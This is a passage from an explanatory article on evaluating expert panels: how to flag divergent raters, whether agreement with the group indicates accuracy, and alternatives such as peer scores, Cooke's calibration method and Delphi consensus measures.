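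Estimating an individual examiner's strictness still took a lot of data. The standard deviation of strictness was 0.33 on the model's scale, and the standard error of one examiner's estimate was 0.19 after 50 candidates, 0.13 after 100 and 0.07 after 400. The estimates had an overall reliability of 0.70, so about 30% of their variance was noise. McManus and colleagues advise caution with estimates for individual examiners. By the same measure, the thirty-nine rhos in the security study have a reliability of only about 0.39 (own calculation).

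McManus and colleagues also checked whether examiners' strictness was stable over time by estimating it separately from earlier and later examinations. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.46 for the 749 examiners who took part in both. It was 0.60 for those who had seen at least 200 candidates but only 0.13 for those who had seen fewer than 40. An examiner who looks strict after a few dozen candidates may not look strict in later examinations.

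The size of the problem varies between examinations. *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, a study of other clinical examinations, found that strictness varied more than candidates' ability on a 12-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.96 for strictness and 0.71 for ability. On a three-point scale of overall grades, the two varied almost equally. A board therefore has to estimate strictness for its own examination.

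The Rasch model can also detect examiners whose marks are erratic. It predicts each examiner's marks, and a fit statistic measures how far the actual marks scatter around those predictions. Only 39 of the 1,259 examiners had a value above 1.5, the upper limit of the desirable range. Most of the poorly fitting examiners had seen 50 candidates or fewer, and with rho, too, the raters who look most unusual tend to be those with the least data.

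### Gymnastics judges

The International Gymnastics Federation monitors its judges with a statistical program. Mercier and Heiniger (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, redesigned it using marks from 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016. For each routine, they use the panel's median mark as a stand-in for its true quality and measure how far each judge's mark is from that median. They divide this distance by the typical error for a routine of that quality on that apparatus, because judges agree more about excellent routines than about mediocre ones. A judge's overall score is the square root of the average of these squared results. A perfect judge would have a score of 0, and a typical judge has about 1.

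The program separately flags any individual mark that lies more than twice as far from the median as that judge's usual error, which happens for about 5% of marks. Because it compares judges with their own records, it does not flag an erratic judge at every performance, and it can detect when a precise judge suddenly favours one gymnast. This requires many earlier marks from each judge, which a panel that meets once does not have.

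Mercier and Heiniger advised against scoring judges by how well they rank gymnasts. They simulated 1,000 average judges marking the eight finalists in the men's floor exercise at the 2016 Olympic Games, then compared each judge's marking score with three ranking scores. Counting pairs in the wrong order treats swapping two gymnasts 0.1 points apart the same as swapping two gymnasts 1.0 points apart. Weighting the swaps by the gap in marks made the ranking score agree better with the marking score, and so largely redundant. Giving more weight to the top places made the ranking score depend on luck, because one small mistake among the top gymnasts could hurt a good judge's score. The federation stopped using ranking scores.

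A rank-based score of an expert ignores how far apart the scenarios are in difficulty. An expert who reverses two almost equally difficult scenarios has made no real error, but rho falls by as much as it would if everybody else considered them clearly different. The spacing of the panel's mean ranks gives some indication of the gaps, which is another reason not to re-rank the means before comparing experts with them.

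After the competition, the federation reviews video of performances on which judges disagreed widely, and it imposes sanctions only in rare, egregious cases. Mercier and Heiniger stress that a flagged judge may have made an honest mistake or may be the only accurate judge on the panel. They also found that the federation's hand-picked reference judges were no more accurate than ordinary panel judges, and they recommended that the federation stop giving them extra power. A senior colleague's opinion is therefore not enough to settle whether a flagged expert is wrong.

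In a companion article, *Judging the Judges*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) extended the analysis to eight sports. In seven, judges agreed more closely as performances approached perfection, but in dressage they disagreed more. Heiniger and Mercier interpret this as a systemic problem in how judges define a good performance. When a whole panel disagrees in this way, flagging the judges furthest from the median blames individuals for a fault in the criteria.

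Statistical models can also estimate each ranker's reliability from the rankings alone. *Partition-Mallows Model and Its Inference for Rank Aggregation* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) does this by separating relevant items from background items and modelling the order of the relevant ones. Such a model has no independent standard to show when an isolated ranker is right.

### A defensible procedure

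For a panel of about forty, organisers could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the rule in advance.** Decide before seeing the rankings what will count as a flag and what will happen next, so that nobody can choose a cut-off that catches a particular person.
2. **Collect enough judgements.** To have an 80% chance of detecting one named expert whose underlying rho is 0.3 when the typical expert's is 0.75, a panel needs about 18 items. To do this while checking all forty experts with a correction, it needs about 39, or five separate lists of ten (own calculations).
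3. **Look for camps first.** A member of a minority camp may have a low correlation with the panel but a high one with several colleagues. That person is not an isolated outlier.
4. **Compute each expert's leave-one-out correlation with the mean ranks,** and report its interval.
5. **Compare the spread of the correlations with the spread that noise would produce.** If they are about the same, stop, because the data give no reason to single anybody out.
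6. **Flag only values that are too low for the whole panel.** One way is to simulate many panels in which all the experts are equally close to a shared order, and record the lowest correlation in each. An expert whose correlation is below all but 5% of those lowest values is unusual even for the lowest member of a panel.

With ten items, this procedure will often flag nobody, because ten items provide little information about one rater. Lowering the threshold would only add false flags.

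### After a flag

The easiest explanation to check is a reversed scale. An expert who agrees with the panel but numbers the items from the wrong end will have a strongly negative rho, and reversing the ranks will make it strongly positive. None of the five security experts fits this pattern, since reversing the ranking of the expert with the lowest rho would only change that rho from -0.16 to 0.16. Organisers should also look for copying errors and for one or two items that account for most of the difference.

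The next step is to ask for reasons, because an expert may have understood an item differently, assumed a different kind of attacker or known about a recent technique. However, experts who learn that they stand alone may give in. Mercier and Heiniger cite research showing that gymnastics judges adapt their marks to those of the rest of the panel when they receive open feedback. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking several experts to explain their rankings, including some who agreed with the panel, without telling them who diverged.

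Repeating the task can show whether an expert's divergence lasts. If the expert ranks the same items again some weeks later and gives a similar order, the first ranking was probably not careless. Having the panel rank new items tests whether the expert's disagreement extends beyond the original list.

The expert with a rho of -0.16 would have an expected rho of about 0.5 on ten new scenarios even if nothing had changed, because part of the low value was bad luck. If the organisers had sent that expert on a training course in between, they might credit the course with the whole improvement. To test the course fairly, they would need a comparison group of similarly low-scoring experts who did not attend.

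Miller and colleagues do not regard outliers as mistaken. They suggest training for those who turn out to be less experienced or less skilled. They think outliers with new knowledge have an important role in challenging "group think", so contact with any outlier must be managed carefully. They also suggest that their method can identify people who consistently judge differently from the norm, but one exercise with ten scenarios cannot show whether anybody does so consistently.

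## Whether agreement with the group indicates accuracy

Organisers who flag experts for diverging from the panel usually assume that the panel is closer to the truth than those experts are. A simple model shows when this holds. It divides each judgement into three parts:

judgement = truth + shared error + own error.

Shared error is any mistake the raters make in common, for example because they all trained on the same cases or read the same misleading report. Own error differs from one rater to the next.

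Consider two panels of forty raters. In both, own error makes up half of the variance in each rater's judgements. In the unbiased panel, the other half is truth. In the biased panel, truth makes up only 20% of the variance and shared error 30% (own calculations, treating ranks as if they were scores):

| Measure | Unbiased panel | Biased panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise rho | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| W | 0.51 | 0.51 |
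| Panel reliability | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| One rater's correlation with the truth | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| The panel mean's correlation with the truth | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Raters can agree because they share the truth or because they share errors. Truth and shared error together account for 50% of the variance in each panel, so no agreement coefficient can distinguish the panels without a comparison of the ratings with the truth.

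If T, S and E are the shares of truth, shared error and own error, the panel mean's correlation with the truth is

√(T / (T + S + E/m)).

Adding raters shrinks only the last term. An unlimited number of raters like those in the biased panel would raise the correlation from 0.62 to 0.63, still below the 0.71 for a single rater from the unbiased panel.

W does set a limit on how accurate the raters can be individually. As the section on the panel's mean ranking showed, the raters' average correlation with any reference order is √W times that order's correlation with the mean ranks. If the reference is the true order, then

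average rater's accuracy = √W × the panel's accuracy,

where accuracy means correlation with the true order. The panel's accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the average rater's cannot exceed √W. For the thirty-nine security experts, with a W of about 0.46, the limit is 0.68. A low W therefore rules out a panel of individually accurate experts, but a high W does not show that the experts are accurate.

The average can also be accurate when W is low. Forty raters with a mean pairwise rho of 0.1 and no shared error have a W of 0.12, but their mean correlates at 0.90 with the truth, far better than the biased panel's (own calculation).

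### Similarity to others as a clue

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement among experts is a necessary condition for expertise. The arithmetic supports this for very accurate experts. If two experts' judgements each correlate at 0.9 with the truth, they must correlate at 0.62 or more with each other, but if each correlates at only 0.7 with the truth, they need not correlate with each other at all (own calculations).

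Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, went further and used agreement to find the most accurate people in a group. They studied yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has cancer. Their argument starts with one expert whom everybody else is compared with. If that expert is right with probability p and another person with probability q, the two give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong, so their expected rate of agreement is

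pq + (1 - p)(1 - q).

If the comparison expert is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with this expert on 74% of cases, and someone who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. But if the comparison expert is right only 40% of the time, the worse judge will agree more often than the better one, on 48% of cases rather than 42% (own calculations).

When each person's agreement is averaged over everyone else in the group, people who agree more are still more accurate, as long as the others are right more than half the time on average. The proof assumes that people's errors are independent and that each person makes many decisions. Kurvers and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in simulations of ten decision makers. The link held in almost every case, failing only when there were few decisions and the decisions were as closely correlated as the simulation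 allowed.

They then tested the idea on four sets of real decisions with known answers:

| Task | People | Cases | Rho between similarity to others and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting breast cancer in mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Detecting melanoma in images of skin | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
| Forecasting geopolitical events | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Saying which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

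Agreement with the group was strongly related to accuracy. The dermatologist panel had forty members. People chosen for their similarity to others on one set of cases also did better than average on different cases, and about 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify them. When Kurvers and colleagues drew random groups of three from each dataset, the groups whose members agreed more made more accurate majority decisions.

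The method works because the people in these studies already knew enough for their average accuracy to be well above chance in all four sets. Similarity predicted accuracy only on cases that the majority got right, and it did not help identify who was correct when the majority was wrong. Kurvers and colleagues also warn that the link between similarity and accuracy can break down if errors are more strongly correlated in some subgroups than in others. They found no sign of this in their data, but an organiser without known answers cannot check for it.

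Leave-one-out correlation can rank the most accurate member of a panel last. This happens in the biased panel if one member is replaced by a rater who avoids the shared error, and whose judgements vary half because of the truth and half because of the rater's own error. The new rater's correlation with the truth is 0.71, against 0.45 for the others, but the new rater's leave-one-out correlation is only 0.44, against 0.70 for a typical member (own calculations).

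Kurvers and colleagues mention Einhorn's distinction between agreement "in fact", about the decisions themselves, and agreement "in principle", about what information matters and how to weigh it. Rho and W measure only agreement in fact. Experts who reach the same ranking from different evidence are less likely to share an error than experts who all rely on one report, so organisers can learn something about shared error by asking experts for their reasons.

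### Scoring forecasters against the crowd

Forecasters often wait months or years to find out whether they were right. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, review more than forty ways to identify good forecasters. They call measures "intersubjective" if they compare a person's forecasts with other people's instead of with outcomes. In their rough ordering, these measures rank second only to measures based on accuracy.

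The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a forecast made with certainty that turns out wrong, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

The expected Brier score replaces the unknown outcome with the crowd's average forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 60%, and the crowd's average is 80%. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.32 if the event happens and 0.72 if it does not. Weighting these scores by the crowd's probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.40. A forecaster who matched the crowd exactly would get 0.32, the lowest possible value (own calculations).

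Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, tested the expected score in an online study of 406 people, 175 of whom took part in all five rounds. The rounds were about three weeks apart, and participants forecast events such as the price of Bitcoin and the winner of the 2020 US presidential election. Forecasters' average expected scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their average actual scores. When the researchers split the questions into two groups in every possible way, the expected score on one group predicted accuracy on the other almost as well as actual accuracy on the first group did.

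The expected score mainly identified people who made large errors, and was less able to tell good forecasters from one another. A single forecaster chosen for a good expected score was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random sample. However, replacing the whole crowd with its most typical members did not improve the crowd's accuracy. For an expert panel, this supports using agreement to choose a few people to consult later, but not to drop dissenters from the average.

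*The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) is the fuller study and adds a second method, which asks forecasters to predict what other people will forecast. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study with 894 participants, found that comparing forecasters with the crowd can measure skill more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes. This is because a single outcome is partly luck. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecast of 70% scores 0.18 when it happens and 0.98 when it doesn't. The crowd's average forecast does not vary in this way. But if the crowd is badly wrong, this advantage disappears, because every forecaster's score then measures distance from the wrong answer.

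### Peer scores

The people who agree most with the group are not always the best informed. When the events in question are rare, someone who always answers "no" will agree with most people while knowing nothing about any particular case. Peer scores address this by rewarding only agreement beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two people each answer "yes" to half of the questions. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" to 25% of them. If both actually say "yes" to 40%, one version of the score credits them with the extra 15 percentage points. Someone who always says "no" gets no credit, because their answers match others' exactly as often as chance predicts.

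Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, compared five such scores on 14 sets of human forecasts. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the highest-scoring people, keeping ten people or 10% of the crowd, whichever was larger. Across the 14 sets, the mean Brier score was between 0.22 and 0.23, compared with 0.29 for the plain average of everybody. The gain was not uniform, as five of the sets show:

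| Set of forecasts | People | Questions the majority got right | Brier score, plain average | Brier score, average of top people by peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (G2) | 948 | 92% | 0.174 | 0.065 to 0.079 |
| MIT (M1b) | 32 | 76% | 0.347 | 0.108 to 0.126 |
| MIT (M1a) | 51 | 58% | 0.452 | 0.326 to 0.459 |
| MIT (M2) | 39 | 61% | 0.480 | 0.434 to 0.474 |
| MIT (M4a) | 20 | 62% | 0.473 | 0.522 to 0.536 |

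In the M2 set, which is the same size as the security panel, the method helped only a little. In the M4a set, it made the average worse than answering 50% to every question. The method usually did well where most people were right, although this does not explain every result.

The theory behind peer scores assumes that the questions are similar to and independent of one another, and that people's beliefs about a question are independent given the true answer. The second assumption rules out shared error, which an organiser cannot check for without outcomes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to know how far the assumptions hold, so they tested the scores on many datasets.

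### Consensus without expertise

The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau argued against using agreement to identify experts in their 2004 chapter "The vice of consensus and the virtue of consistency", because a whole profession can agree on a mistake and an expert who is ahead of the field will disagree with it. They proposed looking at each person's own judgements instead. An expert should give different answers to cases that differ, and the same answer when a case is repeated. Their index divides the variation in a person's judgements between cases by the variation between repeated judgements of the same case.

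The index can be calculated without colleagues' judgments or known answers, but, like agreement, a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy. A doctor who judged patients' health only by their height would score high, because the judgments would consistently distinguish between patients. Consistency is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, and it can't reveal an error that a person makes every time.

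Judges' consistency limits how closely they can agree. If each judge's repeated judgements correlate at 0.6, two such judges should not be expected to correlate above 0.6 with each other, because random variation in each judge's scores lowers the correlation. If they correlate well below that, they probably hold different but stable views. In 2012, Robert Ashton found that experienced wine judges were less consistent with themselves and agreed less with one another than experts in other fields, such as medicine. This makes it unlikely that most individual wine judges are measuring a common quality accurately. The higher figures in other professions are encouraging, but they do not show that those professionals are right.

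Asking raters how confident they are does not show whether the view they agree on is accurate. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, put people who had done a perceptual task separately into hypothetical pairs and chose the more confident member's answer. This was usually more accurate than relying on the better member of the pair. But confidence followed the majority's answer, whether or not it was correct, and when most people were wrong, choosing the more confident answer was less accurate than relying on the better member.

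Asking people to predict others' answers, as well as give their own, can sometimes reveal that the majority is wrong. Dražen Prelec of MIT and colleagues do this and then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quiz asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many people will get it wrong, while those who say yes expect nearly everybody to agree. If the group as a whole predicts 75% for yes, the method picks "no", because 35% chose it and only 25% were predicted to.

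The method works only if some people know the right answer and also know that it is unpopular. Wang and colleagues used the seven MIT sets to test a version that produces probabilities. It was clearly better than the plain average on three, about equal on one and worse on three. An expert panel could try the same idea by asking each member to give their own ranking and predict the panel's, then looking closely at items where the two differ.

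### Scoring experts on known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in risk analysis, developed a method that does not use agreement between experts. Organisers ask each expert calibration questions, whose answers they know or will soon know, and target questions, whose answers they want to find out. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

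The organisers then calculate two scores:

1. **Calibration.** The three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into these ranges about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did.
2. **Information.** This is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower, since very wide ranges are easy to get right but tell nobody much.

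Experts with a higher product of calibration and information scores get more weight on the target questions, and experts with very poor calibration can get none. With 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value in each outer range and nine in each inner one. An expert whose counts across the four ranges were 5, 6, 5 and 4 was far too confident, because nine true values fell outside a range that should have missed only two. That expert's calibration score is about 0.0009 (own calculation). A well-calibrated expert could receive most of the weight even after disagreeing with everybody else.

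*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* shows what averaging does and does not improve when the answers are available.

In a natural resource management setting, experts answered in two rounds. In the first round, groups of five to nine experts had a median error of 0.032, compared with 0.042 for individuals. Calibration was 0.69 for both. Averaging made the estimates more accurate but did not make the experts better at judging their own uncertainty. No demographic attribute or description of expertise clearly predicted who would do well.

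Cooke's method depends on calibration questions that resemble the target questions. These are easier to find for next year's inflation than for the chance of an unprecedented disaster. His 2025 article, *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns in its title against single-number forecasts. Rankings also omit uncertainty, so organisers cannot test their calibration. To use Cooke's method, organisers have to ask for ranges or probabilities as well as ranks.

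### Diversity and the panel's error

Disagreement has a precise relationship with the error of a panel's average, which the social scientist Scott Page called the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd error = average error - diversity.

Crowd error is the squared distance between the panel's mean estimate and the truth. Average error is the mean squared distance between each expert's estimate and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the experts' estimates.

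Suppose three experts estimate a quantity as 10, 14 and 21, and the true value is 12. Their squared errors are 4, 4 and 81, which average 29.7. Their mean is 15, and their squared distances from it are 25, 1 and 36, which average 20.7. The crowd error, meaning the squared error of the mean, is (15 - 12)² = 9, which equals 29.7 - 20.7.

The identity always holds, but more diversity does not necessarily make a panel more accurate, because adding an expert with a wild estimate raises both diversity and average error. Reia and Fontanari (2020) make this point in *Wisdom of crowds* and test it on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which an average of about 37 economists contributed to each quarterly forecast of American economic indicators. For gross domestic product, a wider spread of estimates went with a larger crowd error.

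Disagreement is a useful warning that a question is hard. Forecasts for the current quarter were about three times as accurate as forecasts for a year later, and about a quarter as spread out. But seeing this warning requires comparing the spread of values on one question with the spread on many similar questions, and a single W for a whole list doesn't provide that comparison.

The economists' average also outperformed individuals less often than the phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests. It beat every economist in fewer than 2% of forecasts and most of them in fewer than 70%. In one case, it was worse than about 85% of the economists. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no shared error, the average beat most individuals almost every time. Shared error among the economists would produce this difference.

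Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) studied mathematically how bias and dependence between judges affect a crowd's advantage over an individual. A simple average of the judgements is not always better than an individual chosen for skill, but they prove that some way of combining them, fixed in advance, always is.

For rankings, the square-root identity plays a similar role to Page's. The mean ranking's correlation with the true order equals the average expert's correlation with it divided by √W. In the security panel, the mean ranking's correlation is about 1.5 times the average expert's, whatever the true order of the scenarios (own calculation). If W were 0.9, averaging would add only about 5%. Agreement reduces the benefit of averaging only because it leaves less individual error to cancel.

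### A W that rises over Delphi rounds

Suppose the three experts above form a Delphi panel. After the first round they see their mean of 15 and move towards it, to 13, 15 and 17. Their average error falls from 29.7 to 11.7 and their diversity from 20.7 to 2.7, but the panel's mean is still 15 and the crowd error is still 9 (own calculations). The experts agree more closely and are more accurate on average, although the one who moved from 14 to 15 is now further from the truth.

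W can also rise without the panel becoming more accurate. If every member of the two panels of forty moved halfway to their panel's mean, W would rise from 0.51 to 0.81 in both. The panel means would not change, so their correlations with the truth would stay at 0.99 and 0.62 (own calculations, again treating ranks as scores). Feedback improves the panel's answer only if the less accurate experts move further than the accurate ones. If the expert who said 21 moved to 15 and the others stayed at 10 and 14, the mean would be 13 and the crowd error only 1.

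Experiments differ on whether a group's estimates become more accurate when its members learn what others think. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about geography and crime, with each student answering the same question five times. Only some saw other people's estimates between rounds. Seeing them narrowed the range of opinions and made the students more confident, but it did not make the group's estimate more accurate. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* also found that social influence sometimes led to herding and made the crowd less accurate. In Dalkey's experiments at RAND in the 1960s, however, anonymous feedback improved the group's estimates more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make them worse.

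These studies could measure accuracy because they used questions with known answers, but most Delphi surveys cannot. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey, Feeley and colleagues asked twelve health students to rank eight statements about teamwork in three rounds. W, calculated here from the published mean ranks, was about 0.19 in the first round, 0.56 in the second and 0.68 in the third (approximate because the published means do not add up exactly). The mean pairwise rho rose from 0.11 to 0.65. There was no correct ranking of the statements, so the increase shows only that the students' opinions became more alike.

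Even that increase has more than one explanation. Holey and colleagues reworded some statements between rounds to bring the students closer to agreement, so the students were not always ranking the same items. Two students also missed the second round, and both disagreed with one of the statements when they returned, so their absence had made the panel look more united than it was.

Discussion does not always produce agreement. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in the relevant risks. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with members of their own group, then with members of the other, and could revise their forecasts at each stage. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a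 4% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the median specialist gave a 10.25% chance. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk 140 times that implied by the superforecasters'.

The two groups cannot both be right, so at least one has a large shared error. Agreement within each group cannot show which one, and it will be a long time before anyone can check the extinction forecasts against an outcome. If the organisers had recruited only one group, they might have seen much closer agreement and had less reason to doubt it.

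Delphi organisers should keep the first-round answers and report W for every round. The first-round W measures how much the experts agreed independently, and any later rise shows how much their rankings converged. Their stated reasons may show whether they changed their rankings because of new evidence or because they saw that they were in a minority.

### Measuring accuracy after the outcomes

Once the true order of the items is available, organisers can compute rho between that order and the panel's mean ranks, and between that order and each expert's ranking. They should report confidence intervals, because rho is imprecise with only ten items. If a panel's ranking has a rho of 0.62 with the true order of ten items, the 95% interval runs from about -0.04 to 0.90 (own calculation).

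Organisers can then estimate shared error directly. If two raters have a correlation of r with each other, and each has a correlation of c with the truth, the correlation between their errors is

(r - c²) / (1 - c²).

This is 0 in the unbiased panel and 0.375 in the biased one (own calculations). A clearly positive value means that the raters tend to make the same mistakes, so recruiting more people like them will help little. The organisers would do better to add people with different training or sources of information.

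If the experts gave probabilities, three further measures are useful. The Brier score measures overall accuracy, but it depends on how hard the questions were. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore describe a standardised version, which subtracts the average score of all forecasters on each question and divides by the standard deviation of their scores. Calibration compares stated probabilities with what happened. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination measures whether the forecaster gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not. Someone who gives every event a 30% chance, when 30% of them happen, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

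One list of outcomes is rarely enough to judge an individual's accuracy. The Good Judgment Project chose the top 2% of its forecasters as superforecasters after seasons of about nine months with more than 100 questions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence tests help predict accuracy before any outcomes are available, but past performance becomes the stronger predictor as outcomes accumulate.

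Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, using more than 55,000 forecasts and the written reasons for them. A language model scored each explanation for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as the use of past frequencies. These scores predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts better than the forecaster's record from the previous year did, but that record was the best predictor when comparing forecasters with one another. Like closeness to the crowd, the explanation scores were better at identifying people likely to do badly than at picking out the very best. An organiser who has neither outcomes nor a track record can therefore use both measures to decide whose reasoning to examine more closely, but a panel that meets repeatedly should keep its forecasts and score them as the answers come in.
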